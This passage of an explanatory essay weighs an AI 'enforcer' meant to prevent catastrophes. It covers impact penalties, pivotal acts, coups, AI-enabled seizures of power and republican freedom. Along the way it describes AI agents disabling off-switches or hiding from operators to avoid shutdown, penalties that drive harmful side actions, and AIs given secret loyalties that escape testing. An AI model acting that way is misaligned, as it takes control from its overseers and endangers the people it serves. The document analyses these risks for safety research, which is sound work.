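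Preventing any rival from arising is a job for a sovereign. People could divide it into tasks for a genie, such as inspecting a particular data centre by Friday or disabling a particular missile, and decide after each task whether to assign another. The recounting problem would then be much less serious, provided that each order really was bounded. But *Superintelligence 15*, another of the reading group's guides, reports Bostrom's view that genies and sovereigns differ only slightly, and that each can more or less imitate the other. A standing order to carry out whatever inspections are necessary would turn the genie back into a sovereign.

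The guide also discusses the drawbacks of human supervision. Daily check-ins might be only a small burden, but requiring humans to understand every decision could make the AI very slow, a serious fault in an enforcer that may have only hours to stop an attack. Previewing each plan may not help much either. If the AI misunderstands what its users care about, it may not know which details they would object to, and may therefore omit them from its summary.

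In a discussion beneath the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a machine that must involve humans in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He preferred one that predicts what its users would say and asks them only occasionally. He thought errors in these predictions would mostly be harmless, since even a crude model of people would predict that they don't want to order their own deaths. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful search for plans might find the unusual case in which people would mistakenly approve something fatal. He expected "try not to have unnecessary impacts" to be much easier to teach than a complete model of what humans want.

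### Penalising large effects

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to turn that idea into mathematics. They gave the AI the utility function

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures how much the AI changes the world, and *μ* sets how heavily the change counts. They put an upper limit on *u*, so that the AI cannot justify a huge impact by an even larger success.

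*R* measures how the world in which the AI is on differs from the world in which it never started. The signal that activates the AI might pass through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, which would make "never started" a real possibility that the AI can reason about. The designers then choose millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, *R* is the largest difference that the AI's activation makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. The designers hope that nobody could take over the world without changing a great many of them.

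Choosing *μ* is difficult. Suppose an enforcer can do nothing, close one illegal laboratory, or take control of all laboratories, with the following values:

| Plan | Success, *u* | Impact, *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Close one laboratory | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Control all laboratories | 1 | 1 |

If *μ* is above 30, the AI does nothing. If *μ* is between about 0.41 and 30, a wide safe range, it closes the one laboratory, as its designers intended. If *μ* is below about 0.41, it takes control of all the laboratories. But if closing the one laboratory would alter the course of history, the impact of doing so might be 0.8 instead of 0.02. The AI would then do nothing if *μ* was above 1 and take control of all the laboratories if *μ* was below 1, so no value of *μ* would make it close only the one.

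Armstrong and Levinstein warned that designers might start with a very high *μ*, lower it slowly through a million settings at which the AI does nothing, and then, at the next setting, skip the safe behaviour and get the dangerous kind. An enforcer is especially prone to this problem because preventing a catastrophe changes almost everything that happens afterwards.

Armstrong and Levinstein's example of a desirable large effect is aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid from the Earth, which a low-impact AI would refuse to do. They suggested using two AIs, Alice and Bob, each of which assumes that the other is off. Alice calculates one coordinate for the laser and Bob calculates the other. Each expects the laser to miss without the second coordinate, so each regards its own answer as harmless, but together the two coordinates let the laser hit the asteroid. This works only while neither AI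 can find out that the other is running. They expected the arrangement to break down with robots that can move around and look, which makes it a poor fit for an enforcer whose task includes watching everyone.

Penalties can also give the AI new reasons to act. Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. Another AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing, and a third builds a weather-control system so that its later actions will not disturb the weather. In these cases the penalty produces infrastructure profusion. Similarly, an enforcer might destroy one army and then help a neighbouring state to arm, to restore the total number of soldiers.

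Armstrong noticed that backup machines cause a different problem. If two AIs can do the same job and each would take over if the other failed, each may conclude that the result would be almost the same without it. Both then assign themselves almost no penalty, even though their combined effect is very large. Any serious enforcer would have backups. Armstrong and Levinstein also pointed out that the AI calculates *R* with its own probability estimates, so changing how it makes those estimates could change the penalty. They were not fully reassured by the argument that a low-impact AI would ensure its successors were also low-impact.

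### Preserving other abilities

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The AI would be penalised for breaking a vase, which reduces its ability to do anything that requires the vase, and also for seizing a factory, which increases its ability to do many things.

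The designers give the AI its main reward, *R*, and a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the AI could obtain on that goal if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then acted as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

In words, the AI works out how far the action would raise or lower its ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing, and adds up the changes without regard to their direction. It then acts on the adjusted reward

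*R*ₐᵤₚ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

where Scale is usually the sum of its abilities if it does nothing, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the AI's ability to achieve each would be 10 if it did nothing. An ordinary action that earns a reward of 1 changes these abilities to 12, 9 and 10. The sizes of the changes add up to 3, a tenth of the original total of 30. With *λ* at 0.67, the researchers' default, the adjusted reward is about 0.93. Seizing a factory earns the same reward but raises the abilities to 20, 25 and 15. Those changes add up to 30, so the adjusted reward is 0.33, and the AI prefers the ordinary action.

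Turner and colleagues chose to penalise an AI for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. They gave the example of an AI that its operators are about to shut down. It can achieve nothing after shutdown, so hiding from the operators would preserve its abilities. Penalising any difference in ability compared with doing nothing would discourage hiding, because doing nothing leads to shutdown, whereas penalising only losses would not.

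The researchers tested the method in five small simulated grid worlds. In the first three, the AI had to reach its goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its own off-switch, respectively. In the fourth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and in the fifth, it had to avoid interfering with a pallet on its way to a person. The full method succeeded in all five worlds, while an ordinary learning agent failed in the first three. A version that penalised only losses of ability failed the off-switch test, as the researchers' reasoning implied. The auxiliary goals were random, yet the AI avoided side effects that nobody had described to it. The researchers normally used 30 of these goals, but five were enough.

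These results support the choice of what to penalise, but they are weak evidence about an enforcer. The successful version had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without such a model, which had to learn from experience, failed the off-switch test. No opponent in the simulations hid from the AI, deceived it or tried to defeat it. The AI also could not build copies of itself or invent new actions. An enforcer would face determined opponents, and its designers would be relying on the penalty in situations the tests left out.

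### An enforcer that must stay strongest

Even a flawless penalty on gaining power conflicts with the enforcer's job. To become supreme, an AI has to become more able to do almost everything, which attainable utility preservation discourages. Designers could avoid this by building the forces themselves and handing them over to the AI, so that it starts out supreme and the penalty discourages it only from gaining more power.

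The conflict returns when a rival grows. Suppose the enforcer's abilities on each of three auxiliary goals will fall from 10 to 4 if it does nothing while a coalition arms, but stay at 10 if it stops the coalition. Compared with doing nothing, stopping the coalition makes a difference of 6 on each goal, or 18 in all, which is one and a half times the Scale of 12. With a main reward of 1 and *λ* at 0.67, the adjusted reward for stopping the coalition is slightly below zero. By this measure, the AI would do better to stand aside and let the coalition overtake it.

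Designers could reduce *λ* until the enforcer fights a hostile coalition that tries to cut its forces. But this would also weaken its reason to accept the same cut from a lawful council. Resisting either group would preserve the same abilities and bring the same penalty, and the AI would have the same motive to resist, since a weaker enforcer stops fewer violations. The main reward would have to distinguish the council from the coalition, but designers adopted the penalty because they expected to make mistakes in the main reward.

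Exempting whatever power the mandate requires doesn't solve the problem, because nearly every kind of power would help. Money could buy sensors, factories could make drones, and influence over governments could prevent alliances. A fixed ceiling on the AI's strength would be clearer, but the AI would eventually lose to its opponents as they advanced. If the AI can raise the ceiling itself, its own assessment of threats determines the limit, as with the stopping threshold. People could decide when to raise it, but they would probably depend on the AI's surveillance to judge its opponents' strength.

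### One decisive act or a permanent guard

The AI may not need to stay strongest for long. Some writers have proposed that it carry out a *pivotal act*, a single large intervention that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Yudkowsky's example, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which companies train most advanced AI. This seems to suit a task-directed AI because the task has an end, after which the operators could switch the AI off.

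Yudkowsky argued that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because any AI able to stop every other AI project in the world must be too powerful to be safe through weakness alone. Even for a short task, the AI would temporarily need almost the same capability and reach as a permanent enforcer.

It is also unclear how long the effect of one act would last. If manufacturers could replace the chips in three years, burning them would gain about three years. Someone would then have to repeat the act, prevent the factories from reopening or use the time to find a lasting solution. Repeating the act to protect the world for 30 years would take about ten acts, and the AI would have to keep watching between them. A one-off act avoids the need for a minimal singleton only if the danger passes or people make other arrangements before the effect wears off.

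In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) objected that merely planning such an act does harm. A company that meant to shut down every other AI project by force would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and the staff might come to distrust one another. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Competitors who learned of the plan would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would race harder to be first.

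Critch accepted that an unsafe AI project could cause human extinction and that the world should not let such projects run. He rejected the conclusion that the first company to build a safe AI must therefore destroy the others' hardware. He thought the company could instead show its discoveries to neutral and influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. He agreed that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but thought AI companies should not be the ones to plan it.

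Some readers thought Critch was too hopeful. One replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, since people generally favour pivotal acts because they doubt that anyone can persuade the United Nations or other global institutions to act. *pivotal acts means something specific*, a post on LessWrong, also defends pivotal acts. It rejects general maxims such as "heroism never makes a big difference in real life", because they don't help people recognise exceptions. That is a fair point, but Critch's objection doesn't depend on such a maxim, because it concerns how rivals and employees would respond to this particular plan.

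In his second post, Critch proposed a *pivotal process*, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system" combining much better internet security with a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Different organizations might design the devices, build them and install them in each country, so no single company would impose the system on everyone else.

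Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vaguer. Whether the network would be a singleton depends on who controls the devices. Even if many groups built it, one body could later control it, and it would be a permanent enforcer if a single command could fire every device. If each state controlled the devices on its own territory, there would be no singleton, but a government could leave its own rogue project running. Another reader asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia, and how often the system would fire at a computer by mistake.

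## How unused power comes to be misused

An enforcer with exactly the right goals can still do great harm if someone else takes control of it. The people who lawfully control it may also find new uses for it, or it may make a mistake that nobody is strong enough to stop. Years of inactivity do little to reduce these dangers, because the weapons and sensors remain ready.

### Fighting for control

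The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that a world authority might cause the wars it was meant to prevent. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that a central authority needs more power to manage states that pose a greater threat to one another. But the more power it has, the stronger their incentive to fight for control of it. He concluded that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war".

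A narrow mandate does little to weaken this argument, because whoever captures the enforcer gains all its power and can ignore its charter. If a state expects its enemies to control the enforcer, it might even start fighting before the enforcer exists, as its last chance to stop them. Bostrom warned that trying to create a singleton by force could do serious harm while its opponents still had significant power, but added that trying to prevent one could too.

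Waltz had in mind states that share little sense of community. In a settled democracy, the party that loses an election lets its opponents control a large army and doesn't prepare for war, partly because it expects to compete again in a few years. A world enforcer would have to inspire similar confidence among governments that have often fought one another.

### The guardianship dilemma

Even if no state attacks the enforcer, its commanders may turn against the council or government that gives them orders. Every country with an army already faces a smaller version of this problem. Feaver's *Right or Wrong?* (2025) looks back on his 1996 article, which asked how a society can have armed forces strong enough to protect it but obedient enough not to threaten it. Getting any agent to do what one wants is difficult, and it is harder when the agent is armed.

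McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, report that 260 coups brought about nearly 9 per cent of all changes of national leader between 1919 and 2004. They argue that a grave outside threat may make a coup less attractive, because a general who overthrows the government still has to face its enemies. The usual view leaves this out, and holds that a state with dangerous enemies needs a stronger army, which is then more likely to seize power.

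Their model has a ruler and a general. Let *S* be the strength of the general's army, which depends on his competence and the resources the ruler gives him. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and the outside threat has a strength of *T*. The army defeats the guards with probability *S*/(*S* + 1) and the outside threat with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). Personal rule is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth *b*, and a coup costs him *c*. He compares

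Loyalty: *b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*)

Coup: *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*

Suppose that his army is four times as strong as the guards, his present position is worth 0.25 and a coup costs 0.3.

| Strength of the outside threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Coup |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

He stays loyal once the threat reaches about 3.3. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always avoid a coup in this model. She can equip the army fully against a grave threat and restrict its resources against a moderate one, though the restricted army may be too weak to win.

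A ruler is at risk when her general knows more than she does about an outside threat. If she expects a large threat, she gives him a strong army, and he uses it against her if the threat turns out to be small. If she expects a small threat, she keeps the army weak enough to be loyal, and it may lose if the threat turns out to be large. McMahon and Slantchev concluded that coups come from uncertainty about outside threats, not from the threats themselves.

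The paper cites research that found fewer coups during wars and international crises. This fits its model, but soldiers at the front also have fewer chances to plot. Danger does not always keep an army loyal. Malian soldiers overthrew their president in March 2012 while Tuareg rebels were still fighting the state, and then had to deal with the rebellion themselves.

The model's reassuring result disappears when the army is a minimal singleton's enforcer. An enforcer able to defeat any coalition has no outside threat to fear, so its commanders would not need their lawful superiors' help to survive. With *T* at zero, the general stays loyal only if

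*S* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/(1 − *b* − *c*)

With the same values as before, *S* can be at most about 1.22. Against a coalition he is 99 per cent sure to beat, the limit rises only to about 1.24. The council would therefore need guards of its own almost as strong as the enforcer, and their commander would face the same temptation.

The council could instead reward loyalty more or make the general lose more by attempting a coup. If *b* + *c* is at least 1, he never rebels, however strong he is. But *b* measures the value of his position as a share of what he could gain by taking over. A general who could gain only a small, poor country might accept a good salary and a pension instead, but the same package would be a tiny fraction of the value of controlling the whole world.

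Uncertainty would also be especially severe, because the council would learn about forbidden weapons and hostile coalitions mainly from the enforcer's own sensors. Commanders who wanted more resources could exaggerate the danger. The council itself might have a reason to keep an enemy in existence, if it felt safe only while its commanders feared one.

Some large armies have nevertheless stayed obedient for generations. The model assumes the general could simply order the army to rebel, but real plotters must recruit other officers in secret and stop the remaining units from resisting. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that this may be harder in a very large and complex force, and suggest this might explain why the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean armies have been politically quiet. Feaver now thinks his 1996 argument was right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice, because thirty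 years of American experience have shown that norms are important. An enforcer with many separate services and a strong tradition of obedience might therefore be safer than the model implies.

A plot within a large force can succeed even if the rest of the force doesn't join it. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a ruler by declining to defend him against an uprising as well as by overthrowing him. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers may have little reason to save the old regime. If a faction seized the enforcer's headquarters, most of the enforcer's staff might wait to see who won and then keep their jobs.

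### AI-enabled coups

Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this protection. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group may no longer need those people to agree. They identified three main risk factors:

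- **Loyalty to one leader.** The head of a government or company could replace people with AI systems designed to obey him personally and not the law or the institution.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone who helps to build an AI could give it a hidden loyalty that tests fail to reveal. If that AI then helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep to themselves the AI systems that are best at planning, hacking or designing weapons, so that nobody else could use similar systems to resist.

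An AI enforcer would make all of these factors worse. It would replace a large human army and police force, so whoever it obeyed would not need to persuade any soldiers. A secret loyalty would be far more valuable in an enforcer than in an office assistant, and the enforcer's builders would have years to insert one before it became supreme. The enforcer's task also requires a form of exclusive access, because it must stop anyone else from having a system that could defeat it.

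A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each conspirator has an independent one-in-twenty chance of exposing the plot, a conspiracy of 50 people stays secret about 8 per cent of the time, and one of three people about 86 per cent. Real conspirators watch and threaten one another, so their chances are not independent, but the smaller group would still be much more likely to keep the secret.

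AI could also make it harder to seize power. A frightened conscript may obey an illegal order to save his life, but a machine need not fear punishment, and its designers might train it to refuse such orders every time. Davidson and colleagues were describing what AI could make possible rather than past coups, so there is little direct evidence about whether AI would do more to help or hinder a seizure of power. Much depends on who trains the machine, since the same training could teach it to refuse orders from everyone except its builder.

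### New uses for an old power

Mandate growth is the gradual or sudden widening of the purposes for which someone uses an existing capability. It can happen without anyone plotting or breaking a law. Building a worldwide surveillance system is expensive, but using it for one more purpose usually costs much less. Suppose that a system to find plague laboratories costs a trillion dollars a year, and that searching the same recordings for kidnapped children would cost another billion. A council that refused would have to tell the parents that it already had the recordings but would not search them. Once it agreed, it would find it harder to justify not looking for murderers, drug traffickers and tax evaders as well.

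The closest thing to statistical evidence comes from states of emergency, in which a government gains powers that otherwise lie unused. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that about 90 per cent of the world's constitutions provide for states of emergency and that governments use these provisions quite often.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, a democracy with a 2 per cent chance of eroding in an ordinary year would have a 3.5 per cent chance under an emergency. They measured the health of democracy with ratings from V-Dem, a research institute that draws on the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. They found 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown in these ratings, and their analysis allowed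 for other influences such as economic development and inequality, as they explained in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). When serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy went on to collapse in 86 per cent of cases.

Whether declaring an emergency causes democratic decline is harder to establish. A leader who already intends to dismantle a democracy has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an economic crisis could lead to both the declaration and the decline. In an earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse. That version put the increase at 59 per cent, so the exact figure depends on the method of analysis. The study also measured democratic decline in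 general, not whether particular powers came to be used for new purposes.

Turkey shows more directly how a security power can spread to much of public life. After part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency to root out those responsible. The constitution let him issue decrees with the force of law on matters that the emergency made necessary. According to Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut down 1,500 civil groups. It also arrested journalists and closed independent news outlets.

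Terrorism can have a similar effect without any formal emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that attacks harm democracy less through emergency powers than through either the growth of a repressive state apparatus or populist politics. This suggests that strict rules for declaring emergencies in an enforcer's charter would leave much of the danger in place, because the apparatus would already exist. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a related pattern in India, where a long series of presidential orders, issued on the government's initiative, amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

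A power that leaders may use only in a crisis gives them a reason to want a crisis. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, a study of 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments, argues that emergency powers encourage leaders to invite crises. If an enforcer could act only against forbidden weapons, its controllers would have a similar reason to find some.

Mandate growth can sometimes be reversed. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards as a wartime measure in 1939, but the police kept demanding them from motorists after the war. A court convicted a driver named Clarence Willcock for refusing to show his in 1950. On appeal, the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for routinely using a wartime security power, and the government abolished the cards in 1952. The police had no means of defying the judges or the government, but an enforcer able to defeat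 everyone would, so a similar ruling would work only if the enforcer was disposed to obey it or physically unable to disobey.

People can push to extend a singleton's powers even if the machine has no ambition. In Turkey an elected president widened the use of emergency powers, and in the example of the kidnapped children the pressure comes from parents and voters. Bostrom was right that a singleton need not expand its powers as large bureaucracies tend to, since a machine might not want a larger budget or a promotion. But if it simply obeyed the council, it would carry out each extension. To resist, it would have to refuse orders from the council, its lawful master, which would then also have difficulty correcting it if it was wrong.

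### Mistakes that nobody can stop

An enforcer may also misuse its power with good intentions and within its mandate. False alarms are common in any search for rare violations, and some would survive every check. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they claimed it had forbidden weapons. Inspectors searched afterwards and found no stockpiles. France, Germany and Russia had opposed the invasion but could not stop it. Still, the lack of United Nations approval, a long insurgency and angry voters at home made a repeat less likely.

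An enforcer could destroy a vaccine laboratory that it mistook for a weapons plant, and it would face no force comparable to its own. Its victims could protest, but they could not make the next raid harder or protect the next laboratory. If they tried to defend themselves, the enforcer might take this as proof that it had been right and respond with more force, so one mistake could lead to a war that the enforcer was certain to win.

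Bostrom described several processes that limit the damage when an ordinary state goes wrong. Rivals may overtake or invade a state that adopts a ruinous economic system. Some of its people may emigrate. Science and technology from abroad may eventually reach those who stay, and the example of more successful countries may inspire them to reform or overthrow the government. None of these processes would operate in a bad singleton that ruled everything, because no other societies would exist outside it. He suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger.

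A minimal singleton would preserve more of these protections than a world government that ran everything. If it only banned engineered plagues, countries could still compete and copy their neighbours' schools and courts, and people could still leave a badly run country. Only the matters the enforcer controlled would lack these protections. Nobody could emigrate to a place with a more careful enforcer, or point to one where a milder rule had worked just as well. If the ban was so strict that it prevented a cure for cancer, people might never find out, because no country would be free to develop the cure. If the mandate grew, more matters would lose these protections.

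*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines how long the worst outcome might last: a world government that tries to control nearly every part of life. Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed from within, after the deaths of leaders who had been determined to preserve the system. Caplan thought that seeing how much richer and freer people were elsewhere helped reformers lose faith in their own system. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign armies to fear and no richer, freer countries to be compared with. Better surveillance would help it find dissidents, and medicine that greatly extended life could let it avoid the risks of choosing a new leader.

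Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5 per cent. He lowered that to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it fell to one. He therefore attributed much of the danger to the loss of independent countries. These figures are only informed guesses, drawn from a handful of regimes, none of which lasted a century.

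A minimal singleton would start between these cases, with many countries that govern themselves but can no longer resist the centre. Caplan's higher figure does not apply to it directly, because it would not be totalitarian, but the figure would become relevant if someone seized the enforcer or its mandate grew without limit. Bostrom similarly thought that a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent any challenge from within. This stability would also protect a good enforcer from being overthrown, but a founder cannot ensure that only a good enforcer would have it.

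### Adding up the risk

Like the yearly risk of a rival, a small yearly chance of irreversible misuse adds up. If that chance is *m*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that misuse happens at least once in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. The yearly figure is only an illustration, but not an especially pessimistic one. If there were about 100 states on average between 1919 and 2004, the 260 coups in that period amount to roughly 3 per cent per state each year. The comparison is loose, because many of those states were poor and unstable and later governments could undo most of the coups. But it does suggest that an enforcer with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would be far more secure than the average government has been.

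An enforcer may be worth having despite the risk of misuse, because the world without one may be more dangerous. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that someone causes a global catastrophe, and that an enforcer would prevent 80 per cent of these catastrophes but add a 0.1 per cent annual chance of misuse. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.1 per cent a year, and the combined risk of catastrophe or misuse would be about 0.2 per cent.

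| | Yearly chance of disaster | Over a century | Over a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0.5% | 39% | 99% |
| Enforcer | 0.2% | 18% | 86% |

The enforcer more than halves the risk over a century but only delays disaster over the longer period. In general, if the yearly chance of catastrophe without an enforcer is *a*, and the enforcer prevents a proportion *k* of catastrophes, it lowers the total risk when

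*ka* > *m*

In this example, the enforcer reduces the total risk if the original danger is above 0.125 per cent a year. If the danger is 0.05 per cent, the enforcer removes 0.04 percentage points of risk but adds 0.1, which more than doubles the total.

The calculation also treats the two disasters as equally bad. If misuse is *w* times as bad as the catastrophe, the condition for a single year becomes *ka* > *wm*, so the enforcer in the example is worthwhile only if *w* is less than 4. For someone who thinks human extinction is the worst possible outcome, *w* might be well below 1, since people under a tyranny could still hope to escape it. But Bostrom's definition of devastation includes the death of 15 per cent of humanity, from which the survivors might recover within a few generations. A permanent tyranny could easily be more than four times as bad as that.

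The limit on *w* also depends on the time horizon. If we count only the first disaster, the limit is about 3.3 over a century but about 1.3 over a thousand years. In the long run some disaster is almost certain with or without the enforcer, so the enforcer mainly changes which kind it is. This calculation ignores the value of the years before a disaster. Several extra centuries of peace could be worth a great deal even if they eventually ended.

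These long-run results no longer hold if the yearly chance of misuse falls fast enough. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every 50 years, perhaps because people learn how to build better safeguards, the cumulative chance is about 5 per cent over the first century and never exceeds about 7 per cent, however long the enforcer lasts. If the yearly chance instead doubles every 50 years, because each new purpose creates more opportunities for abuse, the cumulative chance is about 19 per cent over the first century.

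The original danger may also pass while the enforcer remains. Suppose the 0.5 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe lasts for 50 years, until scientists find a reliable defence, and then drops to zero. Without an enforcer, the total chance of disaster is about 22 per cent. With an enforcer that cannot be dismantled, the total is lower at first but keeps rising, and it passes 22 per cent after about 200 years. A founder who expects the danger to be temporary therefore has a strong reason to make the enforcer temporary too.

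Even a century without misuse of power may be only weak evidence that an enforcer is safe. Suppose an enforcer is equally likely to be a safe kind, with a 0.01 per cent chance of misuse each year, or a dangerous kind, with a 0.19 per cent chance. A century without misuse would raise the probability that it is safe from 50 to only about 54 per cent, because even the dangerous kind would have an 83 per cent chance of lasting that long without misuse. Raising the probability to about 86 per cent would take a thousand years without misuse.

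## Whether power that is never used still takes away freedom

People usually worry that unused power will be misused, but it may take away freedom even if it never is. Suppose the enforcer sits idle for a thousand years because nobody breaks its rule. On one understanding of freedom, the people living under it have lost almost none, but on another, none of them has been free, because they did as they liked only for as long as the enforcer let them.

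### The kindly master

Under the view of freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin made famous as negative liberty, a person is free to make a choice when nobody blocks her options or attaches penalties to them. Under the view of freedom as non-domination, her freedom also depends on whether anybody *could* interfere with her at will. Defenders of this view call themselves republicans after the Roman republic, where *dominatio* meant the relationship between a master and a slave. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed it in *Republicanism* (1997), and the historian Quentin Skinner traced its past in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998). In *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (2002), Pettit argued that a small amendment to Skinner's version would make it equivalent to his own.

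Republicans' favourite example is a slave whose master is fond of him and lets him do whatever he wants. If freedom is the absence of interference, he may be as free as anyone else in the city. Republicans say he is still a slave, because he acts only with permission and would lose everything if his master's mood changed. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017), a critique of Pettit, repeats two of Pettit's other illustrations. In one, a horse runs where it likes while its rider holds the reins. In the other, a doorkeeper can shut any of a set of open doors, and he has the same power over people who want to pass however unlikely he is to use it.

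Interference can also happen without domination. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks for it. When he asks for the key and she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set. Republicans can therefore accept laws and police, as long as the people who are subject to them also control them.

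Pettit counts a credible threat as interference, so even an idle enforcer interferes a little, by attaching a penalty to the forbidden act. Suppose a woman has 1,000 choices that matter to her. The enforcer forbids one of them, and each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone will misuse the enforcer to take away 500 others. Her expected loss in the first year is 1 + 0.001 × 500, or 1.5 choices. Suppose also that the enforcer could block 900 of her choices and that she has no control over it. A republican would say that she makes all 900 by permission, and would say the same if the chance of misuse were zero.

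### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined computers taking control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who fear this future try to work out how to make such machines friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would not leave us free. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, breaks the argument into steps, which come to this:

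1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything able to interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us, whether or not it ever does so.
4. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. We should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

In 1997, Pettit defined interference as arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected. He has since used the word "uncontrolled", which makes it clearer that even helpful interference can qualify.

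Sparrow argues that the fourth premise holds even if the machine is friendly and would interfere only for our good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He sees more merit in a machine that asks people what they want and does it, as a government's civil service might. But he says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold it must listen to objections, and the people must be able to stop them if they remain unconvinced. The ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that the machine could defeat any such attempt.

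Sparrow argues that even if a machine never wanted to harm anyone, people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if the machine were *unable* to want to harm them. He doubts that such a machine would be a genuine agent or that anyone could build it, and he warns that fixing its motives would also make permanent any mistake about what people's interests are. This is the least secure part of his case. If a machine's motives cannot change, it is unclear in what sense it "could" harm people, and Sparrow admits that the example strains republican intuitions. In practice, though, nobody would know for certain that the motives were fixed.

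Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. People under a superintelligence would fail it. They would have good reason to flatter the machine, much as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and they would find it hard to make plans without wondering how it might react. He concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider doing it at all.

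The argument applies even more directly to a minimal singleton than to the machines Sparrow had in mind. His fourth premise is a prediction about how powerful a future AI would be, and many computer scientists doubt it. A minimal singleton would need the power to override its subjects in order to do its job. The argument also covers enforcers run by people, since human commanders with the same power would be masters too.

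### The comparison with God

Luck tests the argument by replacing the machine with God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could stop him. If Sparrow is right, we should want God not to exist, even if he is perfectly good. Many people who admire republican freedom would find this hard to accept.

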